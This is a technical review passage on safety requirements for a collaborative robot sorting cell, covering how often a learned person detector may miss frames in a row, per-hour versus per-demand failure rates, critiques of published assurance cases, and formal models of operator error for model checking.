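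$$\frac{1.6 + 1.0}{30} \approx 0.087 \text{ m}$$

The integrator can allow for this by making the arm stop earlier. If $M$ is an extra margin on top of $S_p$ and $f$ is the frame rate, the cell tolerates

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{f M}{v_h + v_r} \right\rfloor$$

misses in a row. A margin of 0.26 m gives $k$ = 3, and the arm then has to start its stop when the operator is 1.41 m away. (The perception allowances in the formula also add up to 0.26 m, but this is a coincidence. They already cover other errors, so the integrator cannot use them again here.) The calculation assumes that the reaction time of 0.1 s includes the normal wait for the next frame.

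A fourth consecutive miss breaks the requirement, but longer runs are much worse. If the other errors are also at their allowed limits, four misses leave the arm moving at about 0.17 m/s when the operator reaches it, and ten leave it moving at 0.97 m/s, almost its full speed.

A detector can miss more frames in a row if the arm moves more slowly. At 0.5 m/s, $S_p$ falls to 0.75 m and each missed frame adds 0.07 m. If the arm still stops for anyone within 1.41 m, the detector can miss nine frames in a row. So the integrator cannot judge a detector without knowing the arm's speed, the quality of its brakes and the camera's frame rate.

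The result can be written as a formal requirement. Let $\text{near}$ mean that a person is within 1.41 m of the moving arm, and $\text{seen}$ that the detector reports that person. Four frames span 0.1 s, so at every frame the following must hold:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,0.1]}\,\text{near} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.1]}\,\text{seen}\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point", and the subscripts limit them to the next 0.1 s. So if a person stays near the arm for four frames, the detector must report the person in at least one of them. The controller must also keep the arm still after a single detection, through the misses that follow, or the arm would start and stop next to the operator.

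The formula is in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. *RTAMT* (2025), which presents software for monitoring such formulas, uses the same two operators to tolerate a perception error for a limited time, on the grounds that a small error does not affect the system immediately. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a more expressive language that can track individual boxes from frame to frame. One example requires the box around a detected car to overlap with itself by at least 10% across three frames. An integrator could use a similar rule to reject a detector whose box for a hand jumps from one side of the belt to the other.

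### Why accuracy per frame is the wrong measure

Developers usually report the share of frames, or of people in frames, that a detector gets right. Suppose it misses the operator in 1% of frames. An hour of exposure, meaning an hour in which someone is near the moving arm, contains 108,000 frames. If the misses are independent of each other, the expected number of runs of four or more is

$$108{,}000 \times 0.99 \times 0.01^4 \approx 0.001$$

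or about one in 900 hours. The factor 0.99 is the probability that the detector found the operator in the frame before the run, which ensures that each run counts only once.

Assuming that misses are independent is as optimistic here as it was for the stop signs. If a miss is instead followed by another miss with probability 0.9, the average run of misses lasts ten frames, so the same 1,080 missed frames an hour form only 108 runs. But 73% of these runs ($0.9^3$) last at least four frames, which makes about 79 an hour.

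| | Independent misses | Clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frames per hour | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Runs of misses per hour | 1,069 | 108 |
| Average length of a run, in frames | 1.01 | 10 |
| Runs of four or more per hour | 0.001 | 79 |
| Approaches in which the detector misses the first four frames | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 137 |

Both detectors are 99% accurate, but the clustered one breaks the requirement more than 70,000 times as often as the independent one. Most of the 79 runs would not hurt anyone, since the arm may already be still or the operator may be walking away. The last row therefore measures the danger better. If the operator approaches the arm 20 times an hour, the clustered detector misses the start of an approach about once in seven hours, and the independent one about once in five million hours.

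A less accurate detector can be the safer choice. A detector that misses 5% of frames but never more than two in a row meets the requirement, while one that misses only 0.5% of frames, always in runs of 15, violates it 36 times an hour.

The figure of 0.9 is invented, but simulations support the general point. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and varied how often the car detected that vehicle and how long the gaps between detections were. More frequent detection reduced collisions, but the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

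How errors cluster in practice also depends on the conditions. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety case for perception in automated driving, with a formula that uses the probabilities of errors in single frames to put an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors. The formula may differ between conditions. Rain or snow, for example, can interfere with the sensor for many frames in a row, so that the car misjudges the speed of oncoming traffic and turns across its path. An integrator might need one formula for the sorting cell under its normal lamps and another for the hour when low winter sun reaches the belt.

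### What a failure rate per hour counts

The figure of 79 runs an hour is not directly comparable with the limits in the machinery standards, although those are also rates per hour. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related machine controls, grades a safety function by its average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Performance level b requires less than $10^{-5}$. Level d, the default for the protective stop, requires less than $10^{-6}$. If a factory runs 1,000 functions at the level d limit for 8,000 hours a year, it can expect up to eight dangerous failures a year. Such a failure leaves people without protection until someone notices it, but does not necessarily injure anyone.

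This way of counting suits hardware, where a relay welds shut or a cable breaks and a function stops working. A detector that misses a worker behind the large box they are carrying is not broken in this sense. It works again a second later, but it will probably miss the next worker who carries such a box. Still, a miss can leave the operator as unprotected as a broken cable can, so it would be odd to exclude misses from the safety target altogether.

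Engineers can also count failures per demand, meaning each time the function is needed. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) takes this measure from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and treats each input to the network as a demand, which for a camera means each frame. But the protective stop is needed when someone approaches the cell, and an approach takes many frames. The clustered and independent detectors in the table both fail on 1% of frames, but the clustered one fails on 0.7% of approaches and the independent one on 0.000001%. A target failure rate for a detector therefore has to specify whether it is per frame or per approach.

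### From hazards to performance requirements

AMLAS, the assurance method from York, covers this kind of derivation in its first two stages. In the first, Hawkins and colleagues want the component's requirements to be worded independently of machine learning. One example requires the component to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. Engineers may set less demanding requirements for the component if a conventional device or a person provides a backup, but they also have to consider automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

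In the second stage, Hawkins and colleagues give examples of performance and robustness requirements. The component must find any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, place features within 5 pixels of their true position, and recognise people in any pose and throughout the stated range of lighting. They acknowledge a "semantic gap" between what people want from the component and its written requirements. They do not explain why 0.93 is enough.

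Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, show more of the reasoning. Their starting point is that a car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive three requirements on the detector:

- It has to identify pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from the crossing.
- It must not miss any of them in more than one frame in five, at 30 frames a second.
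- It has to place them within 50 cm of their true position.

The 50-metre figure comes from the braking distance at 60 km/h, but the paper's inputs account for only half of it. A car that loses 20 km/h each second stops after three seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres would cover a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which the paper does not mention. The extra distance errs on the side of safety. The limit of one missed frame in five is based on what the next component can handle. The car's computer may be too slow to find everyone in every frame, and the software that receives the detections ignores changes that last for a single frame. Nobody derived the limit from the distance the car travels during a missed frame.

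The same number can mean something different in another system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake for pedestrians. It requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector misses each pedestrian within 80 metres in at most 20% of the frames. This is again one frame in five, but SMIRK's video runs at 10 frames a second, so a single miss leaves a gap three times as long. The requirement also does not limit misses in the remaining 1% of sequences. An hour of video contains 7,200 non-overlapping five-image sequences, so the detector could miss a pedestrian for the full half second in 72 of them and still meet the requirement.

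SMIRK's requirements also limit missed pedestrians to 7% within 50 metres. If misses were independent, a detector at that limit would miss a pedestrian at least twice in about 4% of sequences, which the 99% rule allows in only 1%. Under the same assumption, the detector would need an average miss rate of about 3% to satisfy the rule, so the 7% limit alone understates how good it has to be.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two ways to find such problems. Experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate the system with a component that meets them. The simulation is more informative if the detector makes every permitted error in the worst possible order. For SMIRK, the detector would miss the pedestrian for half a second just as the car had to start braking.

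The York group has since examined how well the available methods support this work. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature and found that neither AMLAS nor SACE, its companion for whole autonomous systems, gives detailed guidance on how to structure requirements for learned components, how to assess them or how to show that they trace back to the system. This carries some weight, because Hawkins is the first author of the AMLAS guidance. The survey identified several gaps:

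- Traceability: researchers have proposed few concrete ways to link a requirement on the system to the behaviour of a model, especially when developers keep retraining it.
- Robustness: the word has no generally accepted definition, and most work covers one aspect, such as image noise, without considering where the system will operate.
- Metrics: recall, the share of people present that a detector finds, does not translate directly into safety.
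- Data: terms such as "sufficient" need a reference for comparison, and the survey found only one framework that provides one.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend satisfaction arguments, which are arguments for why meeting the lower-level requirement is enough to meet the higher-level one. The missed-frame calculation is a small example, showing why the detector can miss three frames but not a fourth. If someone fits a slower camera, anyone can see from the calculation which number has to change.

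### Dividing a target between components

A detector is only one of several parts that can fail. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe how to divide a target for the whole system among its parts. A team first does a HAZOP study, a technique from the chemical industry, to work out what would happen if a value passed between components were wrong, late or missing. The team then links each cause to its consequences in a chain of events and combines the chains into a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and component failures at the bottom. The probabilities of several failures roughly add if any one of them is enough to cause the next event, and multiply if all of them have to happen together and are independent.

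The paper's example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. If the robot misclassifies an object, it may navigate erratically and then fail to keep a safe distance. The published tree shows how to organise the calculation, but it contains no probabilities and so gives no result.

Suppose the integrator of the sorting cell accepts one dangerous event per million hours and reserves 20% of that rate for the brakes and 20% for the controller. That leaves $6 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour for the detector. If the operator approaches the arm 20 times an hour, the detector may miss all of the first four frames in at most $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of approaches, or one in 33 million. The 99% accurate detector meets this limit if its misses are independent, but if they are clustered, its failure rate is about 240,000 times the limit.

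A second sensor could close the gap if it failed in no more than one in 240,000 of the approaches that the first one missed. Multiplying the two sensors' average failure rates could underestimate how often both miss a person, because a dark sleeve or a reflection may cause both to fail at once. Bensalem and colleagues consider an average guarantee for the whole model enough if perception failures are unrelated to failures of other components. Otherwise, they recommend a guarantee for each individual input, which is harder to obtain.

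The target at the top of the tree is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues find no commonly accepted practice for certifying systems with learned components, and suggest that developers compare them with human performance. For the underwater robot, the comparison would be with the accident record of human divers and remote operators, which they warn may be lacking. A builder of collaborative robots is in a better position because the machinery standards provide a number, even if its unit is poorly suited to a detector.

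### Fraunhofer's person detector

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich worked through every step from safety distance to detector requirement for a robot arm in a production hall (*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, 2026). Workers and automated vehicles move around the arm, which has to stop for a person but not for a vehicle. As in the sorting cell, a laser scanner is not enough, because it can't tell the two apart.

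They require the whole system to make a forceful collision between the arm and a person improbable. For its part, the detector must have a sufficiently low rate of missed people within the stated conditions of use. These conditions are a structured list with limits and assumptions, such as that people walk at up to 1.6 m/s and move their arms and legs at up to 2.0 m/s. The limb speed matters for the sorting cell because the operator reaches as well as walks. At 2.0 m/s, a hand moves 0.10 m during each missed frame, so a margin of 0.26 m covers only two misses.

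The team defined "sufficiently low" as performance level b, or fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, two levels below the default for a protective stop. They tested the detector on 2,520 frames in which they had labelled 7,532 people, including many difficult cases such as half-hidden or fully covered people. It missed 1,897 of them, a rate of 0.2518. This is far above the target, so they considered combining several frames:

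$$0.2518^n < 10^{-5} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 9$$

The team counts the requirement as met if the detector finds the person in at least one of nine consecutive frames, provided the frames are statistically independent.

The units in this calculation don match, because the left side is a probability per group of nine frames and the right side is a rate per hour. At 30 frames a second, an hour contains 12,000 such groups. Even if misses in different frames were fully independent, the detector would miss a person in all nine frames of a group about once in 20 hours of exposure. Reaching $10^{-5}$ per hour would take groups of 15 frames. The calculation also leaves out the extra separation distance needed when detection takes more frames. In the 1.15 m example, a detector that may need until the ninth frame can miss the person in the first eight, which adds 0.69 m to the separation distance.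 One that may need until the fifteenth frame adds 1.21 m.

The bigger problem is the assumption that misses in different frames are independent. Kurzidem and colleagues' own results are evidence against it. Their detector failed on a person bending down to tie a shoe and on one whose body was largely hidden by a box. Nine frames last only 0.3 seconds, and tying a shoe takes longer, so a detector that misses the pose in the first frame will probably miss it in the other eight. Fire protection suits and other unusual clothing could cause repeated misses for even longer.

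The team therefore did not rely only on combining frames. They mounted three cameras on the ceiling so that a person hidden from one might be visible to another, and added a conventional program that detects movement. Both measures are sensible because they address the causes of long runs. However, the motion program may overlook someone who kneels without moving, and movement alone does not distinguish a worker from a vehicle that the arm is supposed to ignore.

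Kurzidem and colleagues think engineers cannot derive definite performance requirements for the model at the outset. They advise engineers to start with an incomplete specification, look for systematic errors, fix them and repeat. They also suggest requirements that are not expressed as hourly error rates, for instance that a very small amount of noise must not add more than 0.01% new errors. Their figures illustrate the method well but do not show that the detector is ready to guard a robot. The team planned a further round of mitigation and testing.

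### Detector and controller together

Other recent studies analyse the detector and the controller as one loop, though mainly for cars or for control systems in general. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) comes closest to the missed-frame calculation. In its example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and tracking software stores recent detections so that it can follow the vehicle through short runs of missed detections. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and a calculation from the physics of braking shows that five more misses lead to a crash.

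A tracker would also help in the sorting cell. When the detector loses the operator, the tracker could treat the operator as heading for the arm at full speed, and the controller could brake in time. But a tracker cannot follow someone the detector has never found. The strictest requirement therefore applies to the first few frames after a person enters the area, when detection may also be hardest if the person appears from behind a cabinet.

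*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of a network's missed detections and measurement noise, without modelling how the network processes an image. The paper establishes the stability of a class of self-driving systems under these errors and applies the result to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Stability means roughly that the car returns to that distance after a disturbance. This is not enough for a robot next to a person, because the arm also must not come too close while recovering from a disturbance.

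*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a worst-case analysis to check whether any permitted sequence of perception errors and disturbances can drive a system into a failure state, such as a collision, within a given time. The analysis needs no assumption about independence, but it does need a limit on the errors. A missed person has no natural limit, because a controller that believes the area is empty can be wrong by any distance. The timed requirement provides one. In the 1.15 m example, three misses let the gap shrink by at most 0.26 m before the detector has to report the person. An engineer can then prove that the cell is safe if the detector meets the requirement, but has to show separately that the detector does so.

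### What still depends on labelled people

The formal requirement contains the term $\text{near}$, which refers to a person, so a tester needs to know where people were and must rely on labels for this. Gauerhof and colleagues require correct labels for all pedestrians in the data, a standard that KITTI would not meet. People also label inconsistently. In an experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, participants labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81% consistent.

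Requirements on runs are especially sensitive to such mistakes. Suppose the detector misses an operator for seven frames, and an annotator overlooks the operator in the fourth. The test results then show two acceptable runs of three misses instead of one run of seven. A tester can avoid this by staging approaches with volunteers and measuring their positions with a separate tracking system, which removes the need for an annotator but covers only the poses and clothes that the tester thought to include.

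The requirement concerns people within 1.41 m of a moving arm, so labels for distant or tiny figures, which caused much of the disagreement over KITTI, matter less. It also limits how long the detector may be wrong, and no collection of labelled images can provide that limit.

Only testing can show how the errors cluster. To show directly that the detector misses the first four frames in fewer than one in 33 million approaches, a tester would need about 100 million staged approaches without a failure. Multiplying the error rates of single frames easily gives numbers that small, but it assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. They are not, because a detector that misses a person bending to tie a shoe in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. A more realistic plan is to stage the difficult situations and record the longest run of misses in each approach. If 3,000 approaches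 contain no run of four, the failure rate in those situations is probably below one in 1,000. Other parts of the cell, such as a slower arm or a second sensor that fails for different reasons, have to provide the remaining reduction by a factor of about 33,000.

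## How are human operators modelled formally?

The missed-frame calculation assumes that the operator walks straight at the arm at no more than 1.6 m/s. This assumption is a simple operator model, a description of what the person may do that is used to predict, test or verify the shared task. If someone ran at the arm at 3 m/s, the protective separation distance in the example would have to be 1.71 m instead of 1.15 m. If the controller still used 1.15 m, the arm could hit the runner even though the controller had followed its distance rule.

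Engineers can describe a passer-by well enough with only a speed limit, but the operator in the sorting cell reaches towards the arm as part of the job. To prove anything useful about the shared task, they also have to describe what the operator does and when.

### Why a proof depends on the operator model

Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues (2018), in *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification*, describe a robot cell with logical formulas about the operator, the robot, the layout and the tasks. A history is a record of how all these change over time. Let $\varphi_S$ be the formulas for the cell, so that the histories that satisfy it are the cell's possible behaviours, and let $\varphi_P$ be the safety requirement. The cell is safe if and only if

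$$\varphi_S \wedge \neg\varphi_P \;\text{ is unsatisfiable}$$

which means that no possible history violates the requirement. A model checker, a program that searches the histories a model allows, either confirms this or returns a counterexample, which is a history that ends in a violation.

Each action that an engineer leaves out of the operator's part of $\varphi_S$ removes histories from the search. A proof for one operator model therefore also holds for any narrower model, but may fail if someone adds an action. In the extreme case, a model with contradictory formulas allows no history, so the checker confirms every requirement. A proof guarantees the cell's safety only as long as the operator does nothing that the model excludes.

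### The sorting cell as an automaton

Suppose the sorting cell has a lamp and a button. While the lamp is red, the arm moves and sorts by itself. When the classifier is unsure about a block, the lamp turns green and the arm stands still. The operator sorts the block and presses the button, which turns the lamp red again.

An automaton can describe the operator as a set of states and permitted changes between them:

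| From | To | Permitted when |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting (hands off the belt) | Reaching (a hand over the belt) | the lamp is green |
| Reaching | Correcting (moving a block from the wrong box) | the operator notices a mistake |
| Reaching or correcting | Waiting | the operator has finished |
| Waiting | Leaving | the lamp is red |
| Leaving | Waiting | always |

The instructions allow the operator to press the button only while waiting. The integrator wants the cell to meet a safety requirement and a progress requirement:

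$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\big(\text{red} \wedge (\text{reaching} \vee \text{correcting})\big) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}\,(\text{green} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{red})$$

The four operator states and two lamp colours make eight combinations, but only six can occur if the operator follows the instructions. The safety requirement forbids the other two, reaching and correcting under a red lamp, so the checker confirms that the requirement holds. It also confirms the progress requirement if the operator always finishes eventually and comes back when the lamp turns green.

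If the model includes an omission, the operator can sort the block, forget to press the button, and leave for good. The safety requirement still holds because the arm never moves while the lamp is green, but the progress requirement fails because the lamp stays green forever. The integrator might fix this with a timer that turns the lamp red after 30 seconds, but then the safety requirement fails even for an operator who makes no mistake, because a slow operator may still be correcting when the time runs out.

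Without the timer, add a reach at the wrong time, which is a change from waiting to reaching under a red lamp. The safety requirement fails, and the checker might return this counterexample:

| Step | Operator | Lamp | Arm | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waiting | Green | Still | The classifier has asked for help |
| 1 | Reaching | Green | Still | The operator sorts the block |
| 2 | Waiting | Green | Still | The operator's hands are off the belt |
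| 3 | Waiting | Red | Moving | The operator has pressed the button |
| 4 | Reaching | Red | Moving | The operator reaches back for another block |

An integrator can respond with a protective stop that halts the arm before a detected hand gets to the belt. In the model, this becomes a rule that the arm stands still whenever the operator is reaching or correcting, and the checker again confirms that the safety requirement holds. The rule assumes that the detector reports every hand. If the model also allows the detector to miss one, the checker finds the same counterexample again.

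### What different models leave out

The automaton is a small task model with two errors added. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) surveys task, cognitive and probabilistic models, and treats human error as a separate topic because any of these models can include or omit it.

Task models break a job into single actions and specify the order in which they should happen. They suit collaboration because they give the person an active part in the task, but most of them describe only its correct execution. Each model is also so specific to its task that a slight change to the task may require large changes to the model. This is a serious drawback for a robot like CORAL, whose task can change at any time.

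Cognitive models describe the knowledge and reasoning behind what people do. The best known, SOAR and ACT-R, can represent an operator who trusts the robot too much. But they have no formal definition, and translating them for a verification tool takes a lot of work and training. SOAR also allows only one operation at a time, so a modelled operator could not signal to the robot while walking towards it. Programmable User Models are easier to formalise. They separate the machine's actual state from what the user believes it to be, so they could represent someone who thinks a lamp is still green after it has changed. But the existing formal versions are too specific to their original applications to be reused easily.

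Askarpour concludes that a safety analysis has little need to consider the operator's thoughts, because only observable behaviour affects what happens in the cell. This makes sense for finding hazards, since the arm can hit the operator's hand whether the operator is tired or overconfident. The reasons for the behaviour matter more when the integrator chooses a remedy, because a brighter lamp may help an operator who misread its colour but not one who is in a hurry.

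Probabilistic models assign a probability to each action. An integrator could use one to justify leaving out an expensive protective measure against something that almost never happens. The main obstacle is a lack of data. One model in the survey was trained on people's movements, recorded by GPS and mobile phones, which can show someone crossing a room but not someone handing a part to a gripper. Another was designed for human-robot collaboration but assumed that the person does everything correctly.

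Askarpour considers human error an indispensable part of a safety analysis but warns that modelling it can produce a huge number of false alarms. Askarpour's survey therefore recommends a task model that includes errors and their probabilities. Its overview table marks only three of 32 entries as compatible with human-robot collaboration, and none of the three has all the recommended features. The closest is Askarpour's own formal model from 2019, which has no probabilities. Some of the table's judgements are debatable. For example, it lists one method as not formalised, although the title of the paper begins with "A formal method".

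### Adding human error

Askarpour's group in Milan developed SAFER-HRC, a method that searches formal models of robot cells for hazards. In *SAFER-HRC*, Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues describe the first case, in which a robot arm screws a workpiece to a pallet while the operator holds it. The checker found that the operator could let go of the workpiece too early. The group also found that an operator who leaned in to watch could be hit in the face when the arm moved back. They added a rule that pauses the arm if any body part other than a hand is at the pallet.

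Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics*, set out the full model of error. It distinguishes errors of time, space and goal. A space error means that the operator or a tool is in the wrong place, and a goal error means that the operator does the right action badly. The time errors are repetition, omission, delay, starting early, ending early and intrusion, which means doing something from outside the task. In simplified notation, the operator starts an action $a$ too early if

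$$\text{early}(a) \;\Leftrightarrow\; \text{starts}(a) \wedge \neg\,\text{pre}(a)$$

where $\text{pre}(a)$ is the condition that should hold before the action begins. For a reach in the sorting cell, that condition is a green lamp. An omission means that the action has been ready for at least a set time $\Delta$ and the operator never starts it.

The model also gives each hazard a risk value of 0, 1 or 2. The safety requirement is that whenever a risk reaches 2, a protective measure brings it down within a set time. An operator may therefore make a mistake, and even touch the robot, without violating the requirement, as long as the cell limits the consequences.

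In *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications*, Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2017) used an earlier version of the model to study an operator and a robot assembling parts on a pallet. Limiting the robot's force was enough to protect an operator who followed the instructions. But when the operator repeated a finished action, the risk of the robot trapping the operator's arm stayed at 2 for two steps in a row despite the force limit, so the group also had to limit the speed.

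The largest case is a workplace with an arm on a mobile base and two operators who can swap tasks with each other and with the robot. The model divides the floor into 23 regions at three heights, giving 69 locations. In one counterexample in the 2019 study, an operator stops the robot to inspect a pallet but sends the signal to resume too early, at step 3. The arm starts to move, and by step 8 it could hit the operator's head or arms. The protective measures keep the risk low by limiting the robot's force and speed.

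Vicentini and colleagues analysed the same workplace and counted 60 instances of 27 different hazards before adding any protective measures. Unintended use caused 45% of what they found, so a model of instructed behaviour alone would have missed a large part of it. One search took about 20 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, but building the model took several days. The searches in the 2019 study took 320 to 480 seconds.

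The team believes, based on its members' own experience, that this is less work than a thorough manual assessment. The team had asked three others to analyse a scenario by hand, but the 2019 paper gives no results. The method found 27 hazards, but without an independent list to compare them with, it is unclear how many it missed. The searches also cover only histories up to a fixed length, 40 and 60 time steps in the 2019 study, which the team considers enough for several rounds of the task.

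For a cell with a learned hand detector, the more important assumption in Vicentini and colleagues' proof is that every protective measure works as intended. Their version of speed and separation monitoring also needs the operator's position to be measured everywhere in the cell. The proof therefore covers operator mistakes only when the sensors work correctly.

### Later work

Researchers have since mostly tried to supply the missing probabilities. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) classified errors by how they depart from a task model. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) later extended the formal analysis to the probability of such errors.

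Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*, let the designer set the likelihood of each error through profiles such as "inexperienced" or "inattentive". Their model also includes fatigue, which depends on a person's age and health. The method runs many random simulations to estimate how likely the robot is to complete its job, such as guiding a patient to a waiting room. The designer can see which kinds of error matter most. The estimate is more informative than a yes or no, but it is not a proof covering every possible run, and it depends on the likelihoods the designer chose. The method covers mobile service robots but not industrial arms.

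*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) calculates how likely a robot that treats crops with ultraviolet light is to injure someone as it changes rows. The person, the robot and the detection system all act at their own pace, and the researchers found it difficult to fit them into a model with a single clock. The sorting-cell automaton avoids this difficulty only because it lets the lamp and the arm change in the same step.

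*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) derives formal requirements for a robot that helps people dress. It describes a study that combines model checking with simulation and physical experiments for a factory handover task. The experiments can reveal that a real person behaves differently from the modelled one. The paper also notes that a published set of requirement patterns for mobile robots does not explicitly include the human team member.

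### Too permissive or too narrow

If the operator model allows any movement at any time, the checker would find a violation for almost any arm that moves, because an operator at the belt is often so close that even a very slow arm would have to stop. The integrator would then have to leave the robot switched off. If the model allows only the instructed actions, the sorting cell passes the check even without a protective stop, although a real operator is quite likely to reach in early at some point.

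*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes a similar range in research on generating robot controllers automatically. Some researchers treat the person as an adversary who always makes the worst move, while others assume a cooperative partner. A third group assumes uncertain behaviour and must then decide how much uncertainty to allow.

Modellers can reply that they don't have to consider every conceivable action. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, uses the notion of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and human-factors research supplies categories of error that make this more precise. Askarpour and colleagues concede in their first paper that they cannot foresee everything an operator might do, but argue that repeated analysis can eventually cover all the significant interactions.

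The categories are useful as a checklist, but they restrict the model less than they seem to, because enough omissions and intrusions can turn any sequence of actions into any other. A limit on the number of errors keeps the search manageable. In the 2019 study, the limit is four during a task of about twenty actions. Askarpour and colleagues call this reasonable for an average operator but cite no measurements. They also propose a rule under which an operator with high expertise, attention and vigour makes no errors, which seems too optimistic.

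The number of possible error combinations grows quickly with the limit. If each of twenty actions can have at most one of the six time errors, there are about 6.5 million ways to make up to four errors and 127 million ways to make up to five. A model checker doesn't have to try them one by one, but the group confirms that a higher limit makes the model more complex and the analysis slower.

Intrusions also have to come from a list of modelled actions. In the 2017 study, the robot and the operator could divide the work in two ways, and an action from the division not in use counted as an intrusion. The model would include kneeling to tie a shoe only if an engineer had thought to add it. Kurzidem and colleagues' person detector failed to detect someone in a very similar position, so a model without kneeling could miss both the unexpected action and the detection failure.

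Even an action that the model includes may not count as dangerous. In another run of the 2017 study, the operator moved quickly towards a stationary robot. The tool reported no hazard because Askarpour and colleagues had assigned low risk to very unlikely scenarios and did not treat a robot at rest in its home position as a source of harm. They noticed the case only by reading through a simulated history.

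It is unclear who should validate these choices. Askarpour's survey found no widely used classification of human errors. Several of the methods it covers, such as SHERPA and THERP, come from nuclear power plants, where operators mostly work at control panels rather than beside moving robot arms. Askarpour considers one list of error types comprehensive enough for collaborative robots, but does not test it against errors that robot operators have made.

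Askarpour suggests that standards bodies publish the most frequent errors in each field, and acknowledges that this would require large collections of operating records that do not yet exist. Such lists would give integrators a common starting point and make it harder to leave out an inconvenient error. But frequency is an incomplete criterion because it ignores severity. Operators may forget the button every day without harm, while climbing onto the belt could injure them even if they do it only once a year.

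For now, the integrator's safety team has to decide, and it can correct the model when real operators behave differently. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes this process for an assembly cell. Engineers verify the cell for all "admissible" sequences of gestures, try it with a real operator, and revise the model, the rules of interaction or the time limits if the results differ. They repeat this until no changes are needed. By then the model fits the operators they have watched, but a new operator may still do something it excludes.

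Counterexamples are useful even when the operator model is incomplete, because engineers can read them and judge whether a person might act that way. A proof of safety deserves more suspicion, since it covers only the behaviour that the model allows. If an integrator uses such a proof in an assurance case, the limits of the operator model belong in the conditions of use. These could state, for example, that the proof assumes the operator makes at most four errors per task and nobody kneels beside the belt.

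## What can be learned about operators from data?

A hand-built operator model requires the integrator to guess how many mistakes an operator makes. The integrator can instead record people at work and fit a model to the recordings. Much of the research on this approach produces motion predictors, which are learned components that estimate where a person's body will be over the next second or so. Their main practical benefit is faster work. In the 1.15 m example, the controller assumes that the operator moves 0.64 m towards the arm in the 0.4 s before the arm stops. Operators rarely do this, so a trustworthy prediction would let the arm keep working much closer to them.

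### Why people are hard to learn from

Operators differ, so data recorded from one may not predict how another behaves. In one experiment that Semeraro and colleagues reviewed, a robot held an object while a person polished it, and the robot had to recognise the person's worker type before it could adjust. In another, people stopped a robot from clearing a table when they did not trust it with an object.

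A person's behaviour also changes over time. Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi, in *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, model hospital patients who tire about ten times as fast as the staff. When someone's fatigue passes a critical level, the robot's controller tells them to rest, which delays the robot's work. Skill changes behaviour too. A new operator in the sorting cell might watch the lamp and reach slowly at first, but reach without looking after a few thousand blocks. Recordings from the first week would then no longer show how that operator works.

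Serious mistakes are rare enough that even long recordings may contain none, and researchers cannot simply provoke them, because people could get hurt.

The hardest problem is that people respond to the robot. If the arm starts towards a block that the operator was about to take, the operator may pull back or choose another. A recording therefore shows how people behave beside one robot program. If the integrator uses the recording to write a better program, people may behave differently beside the new one, in which case the recording describes them less accurately.

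A robot can keep updating its model of the operator as it works, but the model then depends on the operator's actions. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) treats the learning algorithm as a system that changes over time. The system's state combines the operator's position with the robot's current estimate of the operator's intention, and every action by the operator changes both. An engineer can then ask which sequences of actions would lead the robot to a wrong estimate, and how long the error would last.

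### How a motion predictor works

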